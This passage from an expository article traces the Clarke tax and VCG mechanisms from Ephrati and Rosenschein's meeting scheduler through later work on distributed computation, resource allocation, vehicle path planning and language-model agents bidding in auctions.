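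| Schedule-oriented | Complete schedules | Slots × factorial of the number of meetings | Mostly protected | Greatest |

The calendar-oriented design requires little work because users cannot distinguish between meetings. In the example, u2 has no objection to evenings in general but has nightmares after seeing u1 in the evening. u2 cannot express this in a calendar, so u2 gives the evening 4 points and the evening wins with 9. The table of ratings above comes from the meeting-oriented design, which lets u2 rate this particular meeting.

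Both of these designs handle meetings in the order in which users request them, which can waste good slots. Suppose only two slots are free. User u1 has declared 11 points for the first, u2 none and u3 33, and nobody wants the second. If u1 asks to meet u2, the system books the first slot for a total of 11. When u3 then calls a meeting of all three, only the second slot is left, although the meeting would have scored 44 in the first.

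The schedule-oriented design avoids this by comparing complete schedules, but the work soon becomes unmanageable. With 10 meetings and 40 slots, the paper's formula gives about 145 million for this design and 400 for the meeting-oriented one. The authors suggest looking less far ahead or fixing larger parts of the schedule at a time.

The privacy ratings are too high, because the system can read every user's calendar in all three designs. It has this access because a user could otherwise hide a free slot to avoid an inconvenient meeting.

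### Why the system is closed

The scheduler is meant for a closed system such as a company, where employees have to attend meetings. In an open system, u1 could stay away from the mid-day meeting. A company can also give everyone points on the same terms, so that a point means roughly the same to each user, and it can collect the tax by deleting points. It can also stop users from trading points, since trading would undermine the tax.

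The company must also control the list of possible times. In the version with the tax, a user who calls a meeting may not restrict it to particular hours, because the user could then exclude hours that are only slightly inconvenient.

### Points that run out

Ephrati and colleagues prove that, at each scheduling step, users maximize their convenience minus tax by being honest. But points taxed in one vote can't be used in the next, and users can't give a slot more points than they have. After the mid-day meeting, u1 still has 5 points, while u2 is down to 1 and u3 to 6. The researchers consider this an advantage, because users who insist on getting their way run short of points and have to give way later.

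It can also reward dishonesty. Suppose that u1 and u2 have to meet again before anyone receives new points, and that mid-day is worth 4 to u2 and the evening 2 to u1. If u2 was honest in the first vote, u2 has only 1 point left and loses the second vote by 2 to 1. The net gain from the two votes is 1. If u2 instead declares zero for every slot in the first vote, the morning wins and u2 keeps all 4 points. u2 then wins the second vote for a tax of 2, and the net gain is 2.

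The proof does not cover such cases because it assumes that a point of tax is worth the same as a point of convenience. A point of tax may actually be worth more or less, depending on what it will achieve in later votes.

Handing out new points can solve the problem. If u2 received 3 points between the two votes, it would gain a net 3 by voting honestly and only 2 by saving points. The authors want the system to hand out points regularly and equally, to prevent bankruptcy, but they leave the amount to the administrator, who can hardly tell how many points are enough without knowing what meetings are coming.

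Deleting points also gives users a reason to raise one another's taxes, since a user has more influence when the others have fewer points. Suppose the evening is really worth 4 to u1, not 5. If u1 declares 5 anyway, mid-day still wins and u1 pays no tax, but u3's tax rises from 0 to 1. Apt and Estévez-Fernández found that players could lower one another's taxes without losing anything themselves, and u1 can raise u3's tax in the same way.

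The authors did think carefully about applying the limit to each slot separately and not to a user's total. With a limit on the total, removing a losing option could change the result. In their example, u2 has 20 points and likes mid-day and the evening equally. If u2 splits the points between them, the evening gets 79 in all and loses to the morning, which has 80. If mid-day is no longer an option, u2 can put all 20 on the evening, which then wins with 89.

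Any limit still distorts the votes of users who care more about a meeting than their points can express. Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, addressed this problem for a series of referendums in which voters can declare a value of at most 1 for each option. If enough voters whose true value is higher declare 1, the best option may lose. In his design, the fees for later referendums rise when too many voters reach the limit.

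These voters pay their tax in money, through a lottery. A voter whose vote leaves the others worse off by 0.3, for example, has a 30 per cent chance of paying a fixed fee. Unlike the scheduler's users, they can declare just as much in the next referendum as before. But the method relies on statistics from a large electorate, and an office has too few voters to provide them.

### Private calendars and weaker guarantees

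Ephrati and colleagues also describe a version for users who don't want the system to read their calendars. Whenever the system books a meeting, it gives the participants a digitally signed receipt for that slot. For the next meeting, users declare their free slots, and any slot declared by at least one user becomes a candidate. Anyone who is busy at that time can remove the slot by showing a receipt. Users without a receipt have to rate the slot, even if they tried to hide that they were free.

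This works only if somebody else declares the slot. Suppose that u2 and u3 do not declare the morning or mid-day. If u1 hides these slots too, only the evening is left, and u1 gains 5. If u1 declares them, mid-day wins and u1 gains nothing. Honesty about free slots is therefore no longer a dominant strategy. The authors prove only that it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can gain by lying as long as all the others are honest. They acknowledge that a game may have several such equilibria and that getting a group to settle on a particular one can be difficult.

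This version also lets the user who calls a meeting set a time window, which the authors had earlier ruled out to prevent manipulation. Their proof covers only the slots that users declare within the window, so the organiser could still choose a window that excludes inconvenient times.

### The 1996 article

In November 1996, Ephrati and Rosenschein brought their work together in a 54-page article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They claim that the Clarke tax is non-manipulable and individually rational, and that it maximises the agents' global utility, but concede that it is difficult to use in practice. The article focuses on two of the difficulties: how agents can agree without fully revealing their preferences, and how they can vote without first listing the alternatives.

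When agents build the list as they vote, the claims about honesty and welfare also depend on whether the search finds the best plan and whether early votes can influence later ones.

Rosenschein says in *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University* that the group was the first to introduce VCG mechanisms into artificial intelligence. He cites the papers on the Clarke tax (1991), partial revelation (1992) and step-by-step planning (1993).

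## After 1996: what later research adopted, changed or replaced

Parkes and Shneidman (2004) support Rosenschein's claim to have come first. In *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, they cite the 1991 paper as part of the "first infusion of ideas from mechanism design into distributed AI". Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants.

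Three years earlier, Nisan and Ronen's *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001) had given its name to the combination of this theory with computer science. They list the 1991 paper among their references but also cite Vickrey, Clarke and Groves directly, so the citation doesn't show that they learned of the tax from Ephrati and Rosenschein. Their main example is a scheduling problem that VCG payments cannot solve, because the aim is to finish the last task as early as possible, whereas VCG mechanisms maximise a sum.

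Lee (2014), in *Algorithmic and Game-theoretic Approaches to Group Scheduling*, credits the 1994 meeting scheduler with extending VCG to scheduling, on the assumption that the system knows when people are free. Lee studies people who can choose not to attend, which the closed 1994 system did not allow, and who care how many others attend. A schedule is stable if everyone invited wants to come and nobody left out wants to join. Lee proved that no procedure without payments can both make honesty a dominant strategy and find a stable schedule whenever one exists.

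An example with two people and one time slot shows why. Suppose each wants to attend only if the other does not. A stable schedule then invites exactly one of them, say the first. If the second falsely claims that she would attend even with the first there, it is no longer stable to invite only the first or to invite both. The procedure must then invite only the second, which is the outcome she wanted.

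### Agents that compute the tax themselves

Parkes and Shneidman worked out when agents that share the job of counting votes, as in the 1993 schemes, can be relied on to count correctly.

The 1991 table of five agents shows how an agent could cheat. Agent a4 owes a tax of 9 because the other agents get −4 from s3, whereas without a4 they would have had 5 from s2. If a4 helps to search for the others' best alternative and gets the group to overlook s2, they find s1 instead, which is worth −1 to them, and the tax falls to 3. If the group overlooks s1 as well, a4 pays nothing. The proof of honesty doesn't cover this trick, because it assumes that an agent can't influence what the others could have had without it.

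The simplest remedy is to exclude each agent from calculating its own tax. The other four agents calculate a4's tax, and a4 helps calculate theirs. A central program still has to collect the declarations, because an agent that could alter them would exaggerate how much the others like the winning state.

Another remedy is to give each piece of the calculation to two agents. If their answers differ, the central program repeats the work and punishes whoever was wrong. Two agents could still give the same wrong answer, so Parkes and Shneidman suggest occasional checks even when the answers match.

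A mechanism can also limit agents to answering questions about their own preferences, as in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left. If an agent's answers must all fit a single set of preferences, false answers gain it no more than a false declaration would in an ordinary vote. The 1993 step-by-step planner comes close to this design, but the guarantee requires a procedure that always finds the best outcome and the correct taxes, and the planner's search can stop too early.

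All three remedies give a weaker guarantee than Clarke's. If the other agents follow the prescribed algorithm, an agent does best by following it too, even if it knows everyone's preferences. Economists call this an ex post Nash equilibrium.

An agent also gains nothing by calculating somebody else's tax carefully. Parkes and Shneidman assume that it will do so anyway if it has no reason not to, and call such agents "self-interested but benevolent". This brings back a little of the benevolence that Rosenschein and Genesereth objected to in 1985. Parkes and Shneidman admit that the assumption is awkward, because there is little point in sharing out computation unless it uses up resources, and an indifferent agent then has a reason to skip it.

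### Allocation without a central program

Rosenschein later looked for a way to avoid VCG. Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008), in *Distributed Multiagent Resource Allocation in Diminishing Marginal Return Domains*, object that VCG needs a central authority that everyone trusts, and that this authority may have to keep some of the money. They cite Groves, but none of the papers on the Clarke tax.

In their procedure, identical agents share resources such as storage devices, and each additional user of a device adds less than the one before. The owner offers every user the amount that the last one adds. In each round, each agent requests an offer for one device chosen at random and switches if it would earn more there.

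Suppose three agents share two devices. Device A produces a total of 10, 16 or 18 with one, two or three users, and device B produces 7, 11 or 12. Two agents settle on A and receive 6 each, and one settles on B and receives 7. The owner of A keeps the remaining 4. The total of 23 is the highest possible, and all of it goes to the agents and owners. The procedure is also fast. For 100 agents and 10 devices, the paper's formula gives an expected time of less than 185 rounds.

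But the owners may have a reason to cheat. If the owner of A offers only 1.5, one user moves to B, where a second user earns 4. The other stays, because a third user on B would earn only 1. The owner of A now keeps 8.5, while the total falls to 21. Bachrach and Rosenschein therefore limit their result to highly competitive settings, where an owner who cuts the pay loses too many users to benefit.

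The procedure also works only because the agents all want the same thing. It can replace VCG for sharing out storage devices, but it does not help agents whose goals conflict, such as those in the blocks world.

### Plans that change as events unfold

The 1993 planner assumes that agents know what their actions will do. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) deals with plans whose results depend partly on chance. It does not cite Ephrati and Rosenschein. In its example, a dispatcher assigns taxis to customers and knows what each fare is worth, but has to ask the drivers where they are. A driver may lie to get more fares.

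In each period, the drivers report their locations and the dispatcher chooses the assignment with the highest expected total reward, now and in future. Driver i then receives

payment = (the other drivers' rewards in this period) − (1 − γ)V.

Here V is the total that the others could expect at the start, and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each period of delay. Multiplying V by 1 − γ spreads it evenly over all the periods. The dispatcher computes V from the known starting positions, so a driver's later reports cannot change it. Apart from this fixed charge, each driver receives the whole group's reward and therefore wants the dispatcher to have correct information.

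But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose one driver always claims to be at the airport. The dispatcher expects him to move on after each fare, so it bases its plans for the other drivers on false predictions. Another driver might then do better by misreporting her own location to compensate. Cavallo and colleagues prove only that honesty is best at every point if all the others are honest from then on, whatever they did before. They call this a Markov perfect equilibrium. It is a weaker claim than the one Ephrati and Rosenschein made for the stepwise tax.

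The payments add up to zero on average, so the group expects to waste nothing, but an unlucky agent can still lose. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns 0.4 per period, and its partner has an even chance of earning either 1 or nothing in every later period. The fixed charge is 0.5. If the partner earns nothing, the agent is left with 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 per period and would rather quit. Cavallo and colleagues suggest letting agents decide again whether to take part whenever the system returns to a known state, for example if the taxis start from the same places every morning.

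Their dispatcher must know in advance what every outcome is worth to every agent, information that the agents themselves had to declare in the 1991 procedure. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so finding the best plan is usually impractical unless the problem has a special structure.

### Choosing from a fixed set of plans

Designers can also keep honesty as a dominant strategy by using Nisan and Ronen's fixed range of outcomes, though they give up the best possible plan. Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, applied this approach to vehicles, such as delivery drones, that must reach their destinations without colliding.

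Their fastest mechanism draws random priority orders, 100 in most of the tests. For each order, it plans the vehicles' paths one after another, each avoiding the paths of those before it. It then picks the order with the highest declared welfare and charges VCG payments. Since the draw doesn't depend on the reports, no vehicle can influence which orders are drawn.

For example, suppose two drones need the same corridor and whichever goes second loses two minutes. Each minute of delay costs drone A 1 unit and drone B 3 units. If both orders are on the list, B goes first and pays 2 units, the cost of A's delay. If the draw produces only the order with A first, B loses 6 units and cannot change this by misreporting its costs.

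In tests on four maps, mechanisms that searched more thoroughly achieved higher welfare but could not handle large numbers of vehicles in the time allowed. The random method handled them in time and did better than a single random order, which represented the European Union's first-come-first-served rule for drone traffic.

Almost all the payments were zero or very small. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the vehicles hardly got in one another's way, but the payments were also small partly because of the payment rule. Under this rule, a vehicle's path stays in place even when calculating how the others would have fared without it. Vehicles therefore pay for changing the chosen order and not for taking up space. If the list contained only one order, no vehicle would pay anything, however long the delays.

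The mechanism also assumes that vehicles report their starting points and destinations honestly, because a path to the wrong place is useless to them. This assumption would not be safe for the 1991 generator, because an agent could change the ballot in its favour by reporting a false goal.

Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026), in *Paying for Space*, chose the opposite compromise for aircraft that share a landing corridor. Their program divides the airspace in three stages, which keeps the calculation manageable but may miss the best division. They therefore call the system "incentive-aware rather than strategyproof" (a strategyproof system makes honesty a dominant strategy).

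They tested it in 70 simulations with three aircraft, one of which exaggerated its costs by a factor of 100. On average, that aircraft gained from lying without payments and lost with them, though even with payments it gained in some runs. The simulations tested only this one crude lie, and a real operator could look for a lie that suits the situation. The calculation is also slow. The central program took 147 seconds for three aircraft and 924 seconds for five, largely because it has to plan again without each aircraft to work out the payments.

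Neither of these papers on vehicles cites Ephrati and Rosenschein.

### Language models as bidders

The proofs in all this work assume that agents calculate their best move exactly. Many agents in 2026 are instead language models that receive their goals through written prompts. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested how such agents behave in a VCG auction. They cite a book by Rosenschein and Zlotkin on negotiation, but not the Clarke tax papers.

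Three bidders, with values such as 40, 65 and 90, submitted sealed bids for one item, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The experimenters ran 30 auctions with each of two models from Meta, both much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The bidder with the highest value won every auction. With Llama-4-Scout, that bidder bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 auctions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

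Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the guarantee of honesty "does not automatically transfer" to language models. But the theorem guarantees only that an honest bid is never worse than another bid, and is not a prediction of what an agent will do. With a rival at 65, any bid from 75 to 100 wins the item at the same price, so Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing by being inexact. The experiment also did not show that Llama-4-Scout understood the incentives, since a model that just repeats the number in its prompt would also score 100 per cent.

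An inexact bid harms the bidder when the strongest rival bid falls between it and the item's value to the bidder. If the item is worth 90 and the rival bids 80, a bid of 75 loses an item the bidder could have bought for 80. If the rival bids 95, a bid of 100 wins the item, but the bidder pays 95 and loses 5.

Votes on plans are vulnerable in the same way. In the blocks world with future cost, s3 beats s2 by 6 to 5. If a2 mistakenly declares that s2 is worth 5 to it instead of 3, s2 wins with 7. a2 then pays a tax of 2 and ends up with 1 instead of 2, and the other two agents also lose 1 each. The tax penalizes a2 for the mistake but doesn't prevent it or compensate the others.

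### Preferences that depend on a prompt

A stronger objection is that a language model has no fixed preferences to report. It may prefer one option to another under one prompt and reverse that preference under a different prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, presents a proof that VCG therefore fails. According to the theorem, there are always prompts under which some agent gains by voting as if it had received a different prompt.

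The proof mistakenly reverses the sign of the Clarke tax. It subtracts what the others could have had without the agent from what they get with it, so an agent that harms the others receives money instead of paying.

Suppose an agent's actual prompt makes option *a* worth 3 to it and option *b* worth 0, and the other agents together value *a* at 5 and *b* at 0. Option *a* wins if the agent declares its values honestly, but *b* wins if the agent votes as a different prompt would have it vote, declaring 0 for *a* and 6 for *b*.

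| Vote | Winner | Worth to the agent | Payment in the thesis | Result | Clarke tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| As under the other prompt | b | 0 | −5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The lie benefits the agent only when the formula is reversed, because under the actual Clarke tax no false vote can leave an agent better off, whatever numbers a different prompt would have it declare.

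Without the proof, only the observation that preferences can vary with the prompt remains. This conflicts with the honesty theorem's premise that every option has a definite worth to each voter, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which still applies once an agent has a prompt that settles what each option is worth. The thesis gives the example of a bank's compliance assistant that receives different prompts from the bank, its regulator and its auditors. In a vote, these are three agents with three sets of preferences, even though they use the same model.

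The premise can fail if the prompt changes between the vote and the outcome, or if another agent's messages change a model's preferences, a possibility the 1991 paper set aside. An agent that can sway the others may gain by influencing their votes instead of misreporting its own. The tax does not protect against this because it takes those votes as given.

Guo recommends "obviously strategy-proof" mechanisms, in which, whenever an agent has to choose, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of lying. The Clarke tax does not meet this standard because, depending on how the others vote, an honest a4 may end up with a state it dislikes, while a dishonest a4 may get its favourite for free. To see that honesty never does worse, a4 has to compare it with lying for each possible set of votes. A rising-price auction is easier to follow, because a bidder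 only has to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to it. Such mechanisms may suit agents that reason imperfectly, whether or not their preferences depend on a prompt. But Guo estimates that four older language models would still depart from honest play in about 13 to 22 per cent of cases.
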